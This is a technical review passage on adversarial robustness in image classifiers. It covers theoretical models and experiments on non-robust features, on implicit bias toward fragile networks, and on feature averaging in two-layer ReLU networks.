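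Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts the mean of their average to −0.03y, so the sign of the average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. By the definitions above, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95, while the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 and a robust usefulness of 0.84.

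The theorem covers every classifier, not just the average. After the attack, the weak features of a −1 example have exactly the distribution that those of a +1 example normally have. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features look like class +1. In unaltered data they come from the 5% of +1 examples with a wrong strong feature. Under attack they also come from the 95% of −1 examples with a correct one. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so whatever it gets right in one it gets wrong in the other, and the attacked case is 19 times as common. Inputs whose strong and weak features agree have the opposite ratio, so they do not loosen the bound. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has

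robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

against any ε of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99% implies robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% implies at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η ≥ 4/√d), a linear classifier trained in the standard way gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the same distribution yields 95% on both, for any ε below 1.

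The model assumes that the robust evidence is imperfect, that all the other evidence is brittle, and that the weak features are independent. More training data would not remove the conflict, which comes from the distribution itself. The bound depends heavily on p. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, the multiplier would be 999, and the theorem would not limit the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

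Robust human vision therefore does not contradict the theorem. If people label photographs accurately and small pixel changes do not mislead them, then photographs contain robust evidence with p close to 1, and the bound is vacuous for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle cues that people ignore. They also note that a network might use such cues even where robust ones would be enough. In that case a good classifier exists, but training does not find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution where this happens.

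Some of the evidence for the trade-off in real data comes from linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

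Ilyas and colleagues analysed a related case, two normal distributions with opposite means and a shared covariance matrix. The best classifier weights each direction in inverse proportion to its variance, so if the differences in means are equal, a direction with variance 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of one with variance 1. An ℓ2 attacker exploits the first direction because a small step along it changes the classifier's output a lot. They proved that adversarial training leaves the learned means unchanged but increases the learned variances, with the smallest growing most in proportion. At a moderate setting (1/λ = 0.1, where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows), the two variances become about 0.14 and 1.19, and the ratio of weights drops from 100 to about 9.

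Results on such simple data do not always carry over to real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on one Gaussian problem, a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect test accuracy, even with almost all the training data effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on data and robustness and finds that most derivations assume similarly simple distributions.

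### Training on images stripped of brittle features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data and kept the training method ordinary. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, without regard to its class.
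3. Change that second image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it responds to x.
4. Give the result the label of x, and train a new network on these images in the standard way.

The new images should carry the features that the robust network uses. Anything else in them comes from an unrelated picture, so it cannot predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure using a standardly trained network in step 1. All tests used ordinary CIFAR-10 images, attacked with PGD.

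| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images built with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 22% at the larger budget, which is direct evidence that the data matter. But adversarial training reaches 71%, so either the filtering was incomplete or the data are not the only cause. The filter was itself an adversarially trained network, so the method transfers robustness from one network to another and does not create it from scratch.

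Later tests with stronger attacks gave lower figures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built similar data sets and attacked the classifiers trained on them with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In one case robust accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. This test is harder than the original, because changing every pixel value by 4/255 amounts to an ℓ2 change of 0.87. They also found that the result depends a lot on data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training.

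### Training on wrong labels

The better-known experiment keeps the photographs and replaces the labels:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always takes the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image with PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
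4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these pairs only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

An ℓ2 change of 0.5 shifts a typical pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 256. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and fish.

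| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because it labels every cat "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call test cats deer and score close to 0%. A score of 43.7% means that the network often used the perturbation instead, and that the perturbation contained patterns also found in real deer.

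Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the set with fixed targets. When an architecture did better on ordinary test images after this training, a standard network of that architecture was also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. This is what we would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks use the same brittle features.

The result varies with the data set. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the fixed-target experiment in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 42.8% with ℓ2 perturbations and 51.5% with ℓ∞ perturbations. On MNIST, it was 38.4% with ℓ2 but only 10.3% with ℓ∞, no better than guessing.

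### Objections in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies. One comment concerned the random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the target, and a network can learn from the small correlation this creates. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the relabelled images. With random targets it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so some of the success in that version comes from robust features. With fixed targets it scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the change of 0.1 cannot outweigh the feature's original value of 1, which teaches the classifier the wrong class.

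Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), kept the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained only on those labelled pictures recognised 91% of digits. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the first network, so training on them copies that network, a process called distillation.

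Ilyas and colleagues replied that copying a network's features gives good accuracy only if those features are useful on real images, which was their claim. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether every set of labels that agrees with the first network would give good accuracy, and Nakkiran's experiment shows that some do not.

Nakkiran built perturbations designed to change one network's answer without changing other networks' answers. The attack minimizes the target network's loss on the wrong class plus the average loss on the correct class across ten other networks trained from different random starting weights. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. PGD perturbations succeeded 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. In the fixed-target experiment,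 a network trained on images with the new perturbations scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for one trained with PGD perturbations. The first network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, and it scored 75.9% when Nakkiran shifted the test labels in the same way.

So the same network, at the same perturbation limit, has some adversarial examples that carry useful patterns and some that do not. Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no brittle pattern. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and 10% of the labels flipped. A linear classifier can tell black images from white ones under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after an adversarial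 change of 0.01. When training stopped after one epoch, the network was robust.

In their general reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. They claimed that fixing overfitting and similar faults will not be enough for robustness, because networks would still use brittle features. Nakkiran's examples also support the converse, that a data set without brittle features would not be enough if training still overfits.

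### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues argued that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is real, because an arbitrary mark stamped on every cat picture would pass it. They used the filtering procedure to build "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, then trained networks on them without labels in three ways: contrastive learning (matching two altered copies of an image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). They measured how useful each network's features were by training a linear classifier on them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images divided by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on the original images.

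| Data set | Version | Contrastive learning | Worst of the four methods, including supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | non-robust | 0.433 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | robust | 0.775 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | non-robust | 0.074 | 0.134 |

The worst-case figure for the non-robust Tiny-ImageNet set is higher than the contrastive figure, so at least one is wrong, because the worst case is the minimum over the methods. Both are far below the robust set's figures. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one way of learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained contrastively.

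The low scores are weaker evidence than they look because of how the non-robust images were made. Each started as a randomly chosen photograph and still mostly resembles it. Whether or not the faint pattern is a real feature of cats, a method that never sees labels will learn mainly the visible content, which here is unrelated to the label. The transfer results do not have this problem, and they suggest that which brittle patterns a network uses depends on its training objective as well as on the data. Classifiers trained with labels still use these patterns, so they remain vulnerable.

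The patterns are sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, from a list, which label a computer would give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

### Why a perturbation can teach a class

Kumano and colleagues worked out mathematically how a perturbation could contain class information. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is close to zero. An earlier theorem shows that the decision of such a network on an input z is the sign of

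Σₙ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z)

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ their labels, and the λₙ positive weights of similar size. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input along the gradient of this sum, which is Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. It looks like noise because it blends thousands of pictures.

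Let u be this sum scaled to length 1. An attacker who wants label tₙ adds ε·tₙ·u to image xₙ. If a second network learns from the pairs (xₙ + ε·tₙ·u, tₙ), with weights λ′ₙ, its decision is the sign of

Σₙ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ·z) / Σₙ λ′ₙ + ε (u·z)

The first term comes from the mislabelled photographs and the second from the perturbations. Since tₙ·tₙ = 1, every perturbation adds the same vector u, so the second term always has the sign of the original network's decision. With random targets, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image weakly correlated with all the training images, the second term outgrows the first by a factor of about √N, where N is the number of training images. The second network then makes the same decisions as the original network.

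The same argument works if the attacker perturbs random noise instead of photographs. After training on 10,000 perturbed noise images with 10,000 dimensions each, the second network classified the original artificial data with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% when the noise was not perturbed. Networks trained on perturbed noise reached 28–33% accuracy on MNIST and 26–30% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

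The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. For images of equal length, it needs the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N), or 1/150,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Even two images of random noise, at CIFAR-10's resolution, typically have a cosine of about 1/55. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki dropped this condition in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* and proved a similar result for any data distribution, provided that the network is wide enough. Their result still assumes a frozen last layer and only two classes.

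The theory also does not settle whether the class information is brittle, a question Kumano and colleagues deliberately leave aside. In their first model, the perturbation is a faint copy of the visible difference between the classes, which resembles Goh's leakage more than a hidden texture. The fixed-target result is stronger evidence for brittle features, but their proof of it also assumes that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

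Two other accounts explain the relabelling result without brittle patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute it to interference between genuinely useful features. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains it geometrically. In this model, images lie on a thin surface, and the decision boundary runs close to it, passing a distance ε below the cats and ε above the other class. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε, just across the boundary. If a second network is trained on these shifted cats labelled as the other class, and it also keeps its boundary ε from its training images, its boundary ends up nearly the same as the original. It classifies ordinary cats correctly because they lie above that boundary.

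Brittle patterns in the data do harm only if a network learns them in preference to robust ones. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied a structured data model with a robust and a non-robust feature. They proved that gradient descent on unaltered examples mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one.

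## Why does ordinary training miss the robust solution?

Several papers since 2022 have studied a starker case than Li and Li's model. In it, every pattern in the data is robust on its own, and some network both fits the training set perfectly and resists attack, yet gradient descent still produces a fragile one. Many settings of the weights fit the same training set, and a training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind is called its implicit bias. In these models, that bias determines whether the trained network is robust.

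### A large margin in the wrong space

The theory mostly covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The output of such a network is

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU, and the sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. The loss on an example is either exp(−y·N(x)), the exponential loss, or log(1 + exp(−y·N(x))), the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Theorists usually analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

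Neither loss ever reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights lowers the loss further without changing any decision. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction settles. The examples with the smallest outputs then contribute most of the loss, so training mostly raises those outputs. Under the exponential loss, an example with an output of 5 contributes 0.0067, about 150 times as much as one with an output of 10.

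Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky that makes this precise. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss to classify the whole training set correctly, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

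Training moves towards small weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

For a linear classifier, this is good news for robustness, because the smallest w gives the smallest Lipschitz constant. With a hidden layer, small weights and distance in input space can come apart, as an example from Vardi and colleagues shows. The training set consists of d points, where d is even. Point xᵢ has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, so the points are orthogonal, and half of them have the label +1. Two networks with one neuron per training point fit this set:

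- Network A gives neuron i the weights 2xᵢ/d and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 1 on its own point, and every other point leaves its input at −1, well below the threshold.
- Network B gives neuron i the weights xᵢ/d and no bias. The neuron outputs 1 on its own point, but every other point leaves its input at exactly 0, on the edge of firing.

Both networks output +1 or −1 on every training point. B does so with smaller weights, so it has the larger margin in the sense of the problem above, but it is much more fragile. If an attacker adds 4/d of each −1 point to a +1 point, the input to each of the d/2 opposing neurons rises to 4/d. Together these neurons subtract 2 from the output, which drops from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, about 2.8, however large d is. Network A withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2. For d = 3,072, that bound is 27.7, and the inputs have length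 55.

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow ends at a solution similar to B, which this example does not show. Let the m training points have length √d, let each class contain at least a fixed share of them, and let p be the largest dot product between two different points. If m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), every stationary point of the maximum-margin problem is fragile on every training example. The perturbation that changes the prediction is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training points with the sign of their labels, and its length is on the order of √(d/m). There is also a network with at least m neurons that withstands perturbations on the order of √d.

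The same vector works, up to its sign, on every training point and every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever the width or starting weights. Real networks also have such universal perturbations, and the theorem gives one reason why perturbations transfer between networks. Kumano and colleagues used essentially the same signed sum to derive how a perturbation can contain class information.

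The condition limits m to about eight random training points at CIFAR-10's resolution, because two random points of length √3072 have a dot product of around 55 in absolute value. The effect seems to hold for larger training sets, however. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and as many as d^1.5 points (about 32,000), a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped every point on the margin, and at least 92% of the points were on the margin. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These networks were fitting random labels, so the experiments do not measure robustness on new examples.

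Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples. Their data form k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. With at least about k ln² d training examples, a network at a stationary point classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But a perturbation on the order of √(d/k) along the signed sum of the centres flips almost all of its predictions. A network with one neuron per cluster, and biases that keep each neuron inactive on the other clusters, withstands perturbations up to √d/8.

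If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, withstands perturbations on the order of √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, but gradient flow does not find one. As with the earlier theorem, the constants are unrealistic. In 3,072 dimensions, with exactly orthogonal cluster centres of length 55, the assumptions allow nine clusters if the noise has total length 1 and none if the noise is as long as the centres.

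### Averages against centres

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, simplified the cluster model enough to write down a fragile solution and a robust one. The data has K subclasses, whose centres μ₁, …, μ_K are orthogonal unit vectors. The first K₁ subclasses belong to class +1 and the other K₂ to class −1. Each example is a centre plus a little random noise, and its label gives its class but not its subclass. Photographs of cats, dogs, ships and trucks labelled only "animal" or "vehicle" would be a similar dataset.

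The fragile solution has one neuron per class, which points in the average direction of that class's centres:

F(x) = σ(Σ₊ μₖ·x) − σ(Σ₋ μₖ·x)

where Σ₊ runs over the centres of class +1 and Σ₋ over those of class −1. On the noiseless input x = μ₁ the output is 1. Now let an attacker move x by a distance r in the direction −(Σ₊ μₖ − Σ₋ μₖ)/√K.

1. The dot product with each centre of class +1 falls by r/√K, so the first term becomes 1 − rK₁/√K.
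2. The dot product with each centre of class −1 rises by r/√K, so the second term becomes rK₂/√K.
3. The output is the difference, 1 − r(K₁ + K₂)/√K = 1 − r√K.

The prediction fails at r = 1/√K, which for K = 100 is 0.1, a tenth of the length of the input. Each dot product changes by 0.01, but the hundred changes add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small aligned changes has the same form, but sums over pixels instead of centres. The classifier here relies on so many faint differences because its neurons add up all the subclasses of a class.

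No classifier can withstand perturbations larger than √2/2, or about 0.71. Two centres of opposite classes are √2 apart, so their midpoint is √2/2 from both, and whatever label it gets is wrong for one of them. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that an attacker who can move inputs this far causes errors on at least half the data when the classes are of equal size. They also proved that the most accurate classifier for these data, which in effect picks the nearest centre, withstands perturbations arbitrarily close to this limit in high dimension. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict here, unlike in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues.

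A network with one neuron per centre can match the nearest-centre rule, but only with a suitable activation. Suppose each neuron raises its ReLU output to a power p, so that the network computes

Fₚ(x) = Σ₊ σ(μₖ·x)ᵖ − Σ₋ σ(μₖ·x)ᵖ

Starting from μ₁, the attacker lowers the dot product with μ₁ by a and raises the dot products with m opposing centres by b each. The output is (1 − a)ᵖ − m·bᵖ. Setting it to zero and solving for b gives a perturbation whose squared length is

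a² + (1 − a)² · m^(1 − 2/p)

With p = 1, the ordinary ReLU, the exponent is −1, so spreading the attack over many centres makes the required perturbation much shorter. Using all K₂ opposing centres, the attacker needs a perturbation of length only 1/√(1 + K₂), which is 0.14 for K = 100. With p = 2, the exponent is zero and spreading doesn't help. The best choice is a = ½, which gives a length of √2/2. With p above 2, spreading makes the required perturbation longer, so the attacker does best to head for a single centre, again at a distance of √2/2. The table gives the shortest successful perturbation for noiseless inputs and classes of equal size.

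| Network | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron per class average | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One ReLU neuron per centre, no bias | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| One neuron per centre, p of 2 or more | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The middle row is Network B again, so learning every subclass separately is not enough for robustness. The network must also suppress weak responses from the wrong neurons, which a bias does in Network A and the power p does here. Averaging reduces robustness only when one label covers several subclasses. With K = 2, each class has a single centre, so averaging changes nothing and 1/√K equals the optimum.

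### Why ReLU neurons settle on the average

Min and Vidal's explanation concerns the start of training. If the initial weights are very small, training has two phases. In the alignment phase, the neurons' weight vectors stay short and rotate towards certain directions. In the fitting phase, they keep those directions and grow until the network fits the data. The outcome therefore depends on the directions they reach in the alignment phase.

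The polynomial ReLU activation is σ(w·x)ᵖ/‖w‖^(p−1). For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by (cos θ)^(p−1), where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 3, an input with cos θ = 0.1 produces a hundredth of the ordinary response. During alignment, each centre of the neuron's own class pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to the same factor, as long as cos θ is positive.

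Take a neuron whose cosines with two centres of its class are 0.6 and 0.3:

- With p = 1, both centres pull equally hard. The smaller cosine grows faster in proportion, the two even out, and the neuron ends up at the average.
- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 2 to 1, like the cosines, so the ratio stays as it is.
- With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 4 to 1. The larger cosine pulls further ahead, and the neuron turns towards the nearest centre.

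A robust solution exists when p = 2, but gradient flow moves towards it only when p exceeds 2. If p is very large, training stalls because the activation and its gradient are almost zero for nearly every input.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved the radii of F and Fₚ. For a training set consisting of the exact centres, they also proved how neurons turn near the class average and near the centres. They conjectured, but did not prove, that full training on noisy data ends near F with p = 1 and near Fₚ with p of 3 or more. Their experiments with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions matched this. Later papers have proved both halves of the conjecture, under somewhat different assumptions.

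In *Feature Averaging* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Li, Pan and colleagues proved the ReLU half and named the phenomenon. After a finite number of gradient descent steps, each neuron's weights lie close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. Clean accuracy is then nearly perfect, but robust accuracy is nearly zero for perturbations on the order of 1/√K of the input's length. The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes only the limit of infinite training and does not give the weights, but it holds for any starting point. Li and colleagues need a small starting point, a fixed output layer and a dimension on the order of K¹⁰ or more. If the unstated constant is 1, 3,072 dimensions allow only two clusters. Their simulation still showed averaging with ten clusters at that dimension, so averaging probably doesn't require as high a dimension as the proof does.

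Min and Vidal proved the other half in 2025. For any p above 2, gradient flow on a polynomial ReLU network reaches a classifier close to Fₚ without adversarial examples in training, provided the noise around each centre is small. They replaced the logistic loss with squared error to make the fitting phase tractable. The alignment phase is the same for squared, logistic and exponential loss, because their gradients are equal up to a constant while the output is still near zero. Switching between these losses would therefore not prevent averaging in this model.

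The proof also requires every neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random starting weights in D dimensions don't satisfy this, because their cosines with all the centres are on the order of 1/√D. In simulations, networks with random starting weights reached the same classifier, but more slowly.

Min and Vidal also ran simulations with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions to test which design choices matter. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all ended up fragile. The polynomial ReLU with p = 3 came close to the optimum. It failed without the division by ‖w‖^(p−1), although the network can represent the same functions without it. It also failed when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01. An architecture that can express the robust classifier may therefore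 still not learn it, because what gradient descent finds also depends on how the weights parameterize the function.

### Labels for the subclasses

Changing the labels can undo the averaging without changing the activation. Li and colleagues trained a ReLU network, with one output per cluster, to predict each example's cluster rather than only its class. To get the two-class prediction, they summed the softmax probabilities of each class's clusters and compared the totals.

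This helps because the gradient of cross-entropy moves the neuron for cluster j towards each example that activates it, with weight 1 − pⱼ if the example belongs to cluster j and −pⱼ if it does not, where pⱼ is the probability the network currently gives to cluster j. At the start of training with 100 clusters, every pⱼ is about 0.01, so the neuron moves towards examples from its own cluster with weight 0.99 and away from examples from other clusters with weight 0.01. With two-class labels, it would have moved equally towards all 50 clusters of its class.

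Li and colleagues proved that every neuron then aligns with a single centre and that the two-class prediction withstands perturbations on the order of the input's length, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Softmax serves the same purpose as the bias in Network A. As the outputs grow during training, it gives nearly all the probability to the largest one, so small responses to many wrong clusters have little effect.

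Fine labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which the neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, yet it is as fragile as the class-average network. Gradient descent avoids it when the starting weights are small, so the robust result still depends on implicit bias.

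In the first of two tests of the idea on real images, they took a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer ReLU network. They then trained the last two layers either on all ten classes or on two classes, one combining the first five and the other the last five. With two labels, each neuron's weights had nearly equal cosines with the mean features of all five classes on its side. With ten labels, each neuron's weights aligned mainly with the mean features of its own class. This supports the theory only for the final layers, since the layers below had already learned to separate the ten classes.

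The second test used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on the merged CIFAR-10 task and on odd against even digits in MNIST. Across ℓ2 budgets, networks trained on all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than networks trained on two labels. The attack was PGD, so these robust accuracies may be too high.

The comparison also differs from the theorem in how it gets two-class predictions from the ten-class networks. Li and colleagues added the raw logits for one side and subtracted those for the other, without applying softmax. In a ResNet the logits are linear in the last hidden layer, so the result is again a linear classifier that combines the directions for all ten classes. By the reasoning of the cluster model, this should bring back the fragility of averaging. The improvement therefore probably comes from earlier layers, which the theorem does not describe.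 Li and colleagues also point to studies in which labels for the parts of an object made recognition systems more robust, which fits the same pattern.

### Directions that the data never use

The averaging attack adds up cluster centres, so it stays within the directions that the data occupy. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) identifies a separate weakness in the remaining directions. Suppose all inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ within the d-dimensional input space. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace. Training therefore leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace at its random starting value.

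The output of the network therefore changes when an input leaves the subspace, although nothing in the training data ever determined how. If k of the m neurons are active at an input and the starting weights have the usual scale, the gradient in these unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

with high probability. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images had no variance at all in the others and half the neurons were active, the bound would be about 0.48. At that slope, an output of 2 would vanish after a move of about 4, on inputs of length 55. Such a move does not bring a picture any closer to pictures of another class, because it leads away from all of them.

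A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one exists. As in the cluster model, the same direction works for every input. Their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which at 3,072 dimensions limits the network to about eight hidden neurons. They consider this a limitation of their technique. The result supports the dimpled manifold model in the special case of a flat surface.

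Smaller starting weights or an L2 penalty can shrink the leftover weights. The gradient in the unused directions is proportional to the scale of the starting weights, so reducing their standard deviation from 1/√d to about 1/d makes the perturbation needed comparable in length to the input. An L2 penalty on the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², has a similar effect because each step of size η multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the gradient falls to the same level after about 44,000 steps.

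Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions and random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, attacks confined to directions the data does not use needed larger perturbations, and so did an unrestricted PGD attack. Attacks confined to the directions of the data, where the averaging attack operates, were almost unaffected. Smaller starting weights and L2 penalties therefore do not fix averaging.

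The theorem of Frei and colleagues has no leftover weights because it concerns stationary points of the maximum-margin problem, where every neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. In theory, infinite training makes the leftover part negligible compared with the rest, but in practice training stops much earlier. Min and Vidal attribute the failure of their polynomial ReLU network with large starting weights to the same leftover part, since tight clusters also occupy only a few directions.

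### How far the cluster model reaches

All these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer. A four-layer ReLU network also failed in Min and Vidal's simulations, which suggests that depth alone does not remove the problem, but that is one experiment on artificial data. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that, even for shallow networks, theorists can describe precisely where the weights converge only when the data has a simple structure.

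Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU improves robustness on real data in cases where their explanation does not seem to apply. They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, so that the digits acted as hidden subclasses. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. They got similar results when they grouped Caltech256's 256 object classes into ten arbitrary superclasses and classified features from a network trained on ImageNet. But the neurons of the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, and the starting weights had the usual scale instead of a small one. The gain also appeared when the networks trained on all ten digit labels, which leaves no obvious subclasses to average. With higher p, the hidden responses spread over more independent directions, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this accounts for the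 gain.

The model predicts that if the K subclass centres lie at a distance L from the mean image, a network that averages them should fail at about L/√K. Researchers could check this on photographs. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had 4.49% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, so its typical failure radius is below 0.25. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which puts a typical image about 14 from the mean image. With L = 14, a radius of 0.25 requires more than 3,100 subclasses, slightly more than the 3,072 orthogonal centres that the input space can hold. But pictures of the same kind of object differ a lot, so the centres are probably much closer to the mean, and with L = 3 the same radius requires only 144 subclasses. None of these papers measures L or K for photographs.

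Orthogonality also means the cluster centres can never outnumber the dimensions, so a hidden layer with enough neurons can always give each subclass its own orthogonal direction. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot do this, and the cluster theorems do not cover it.

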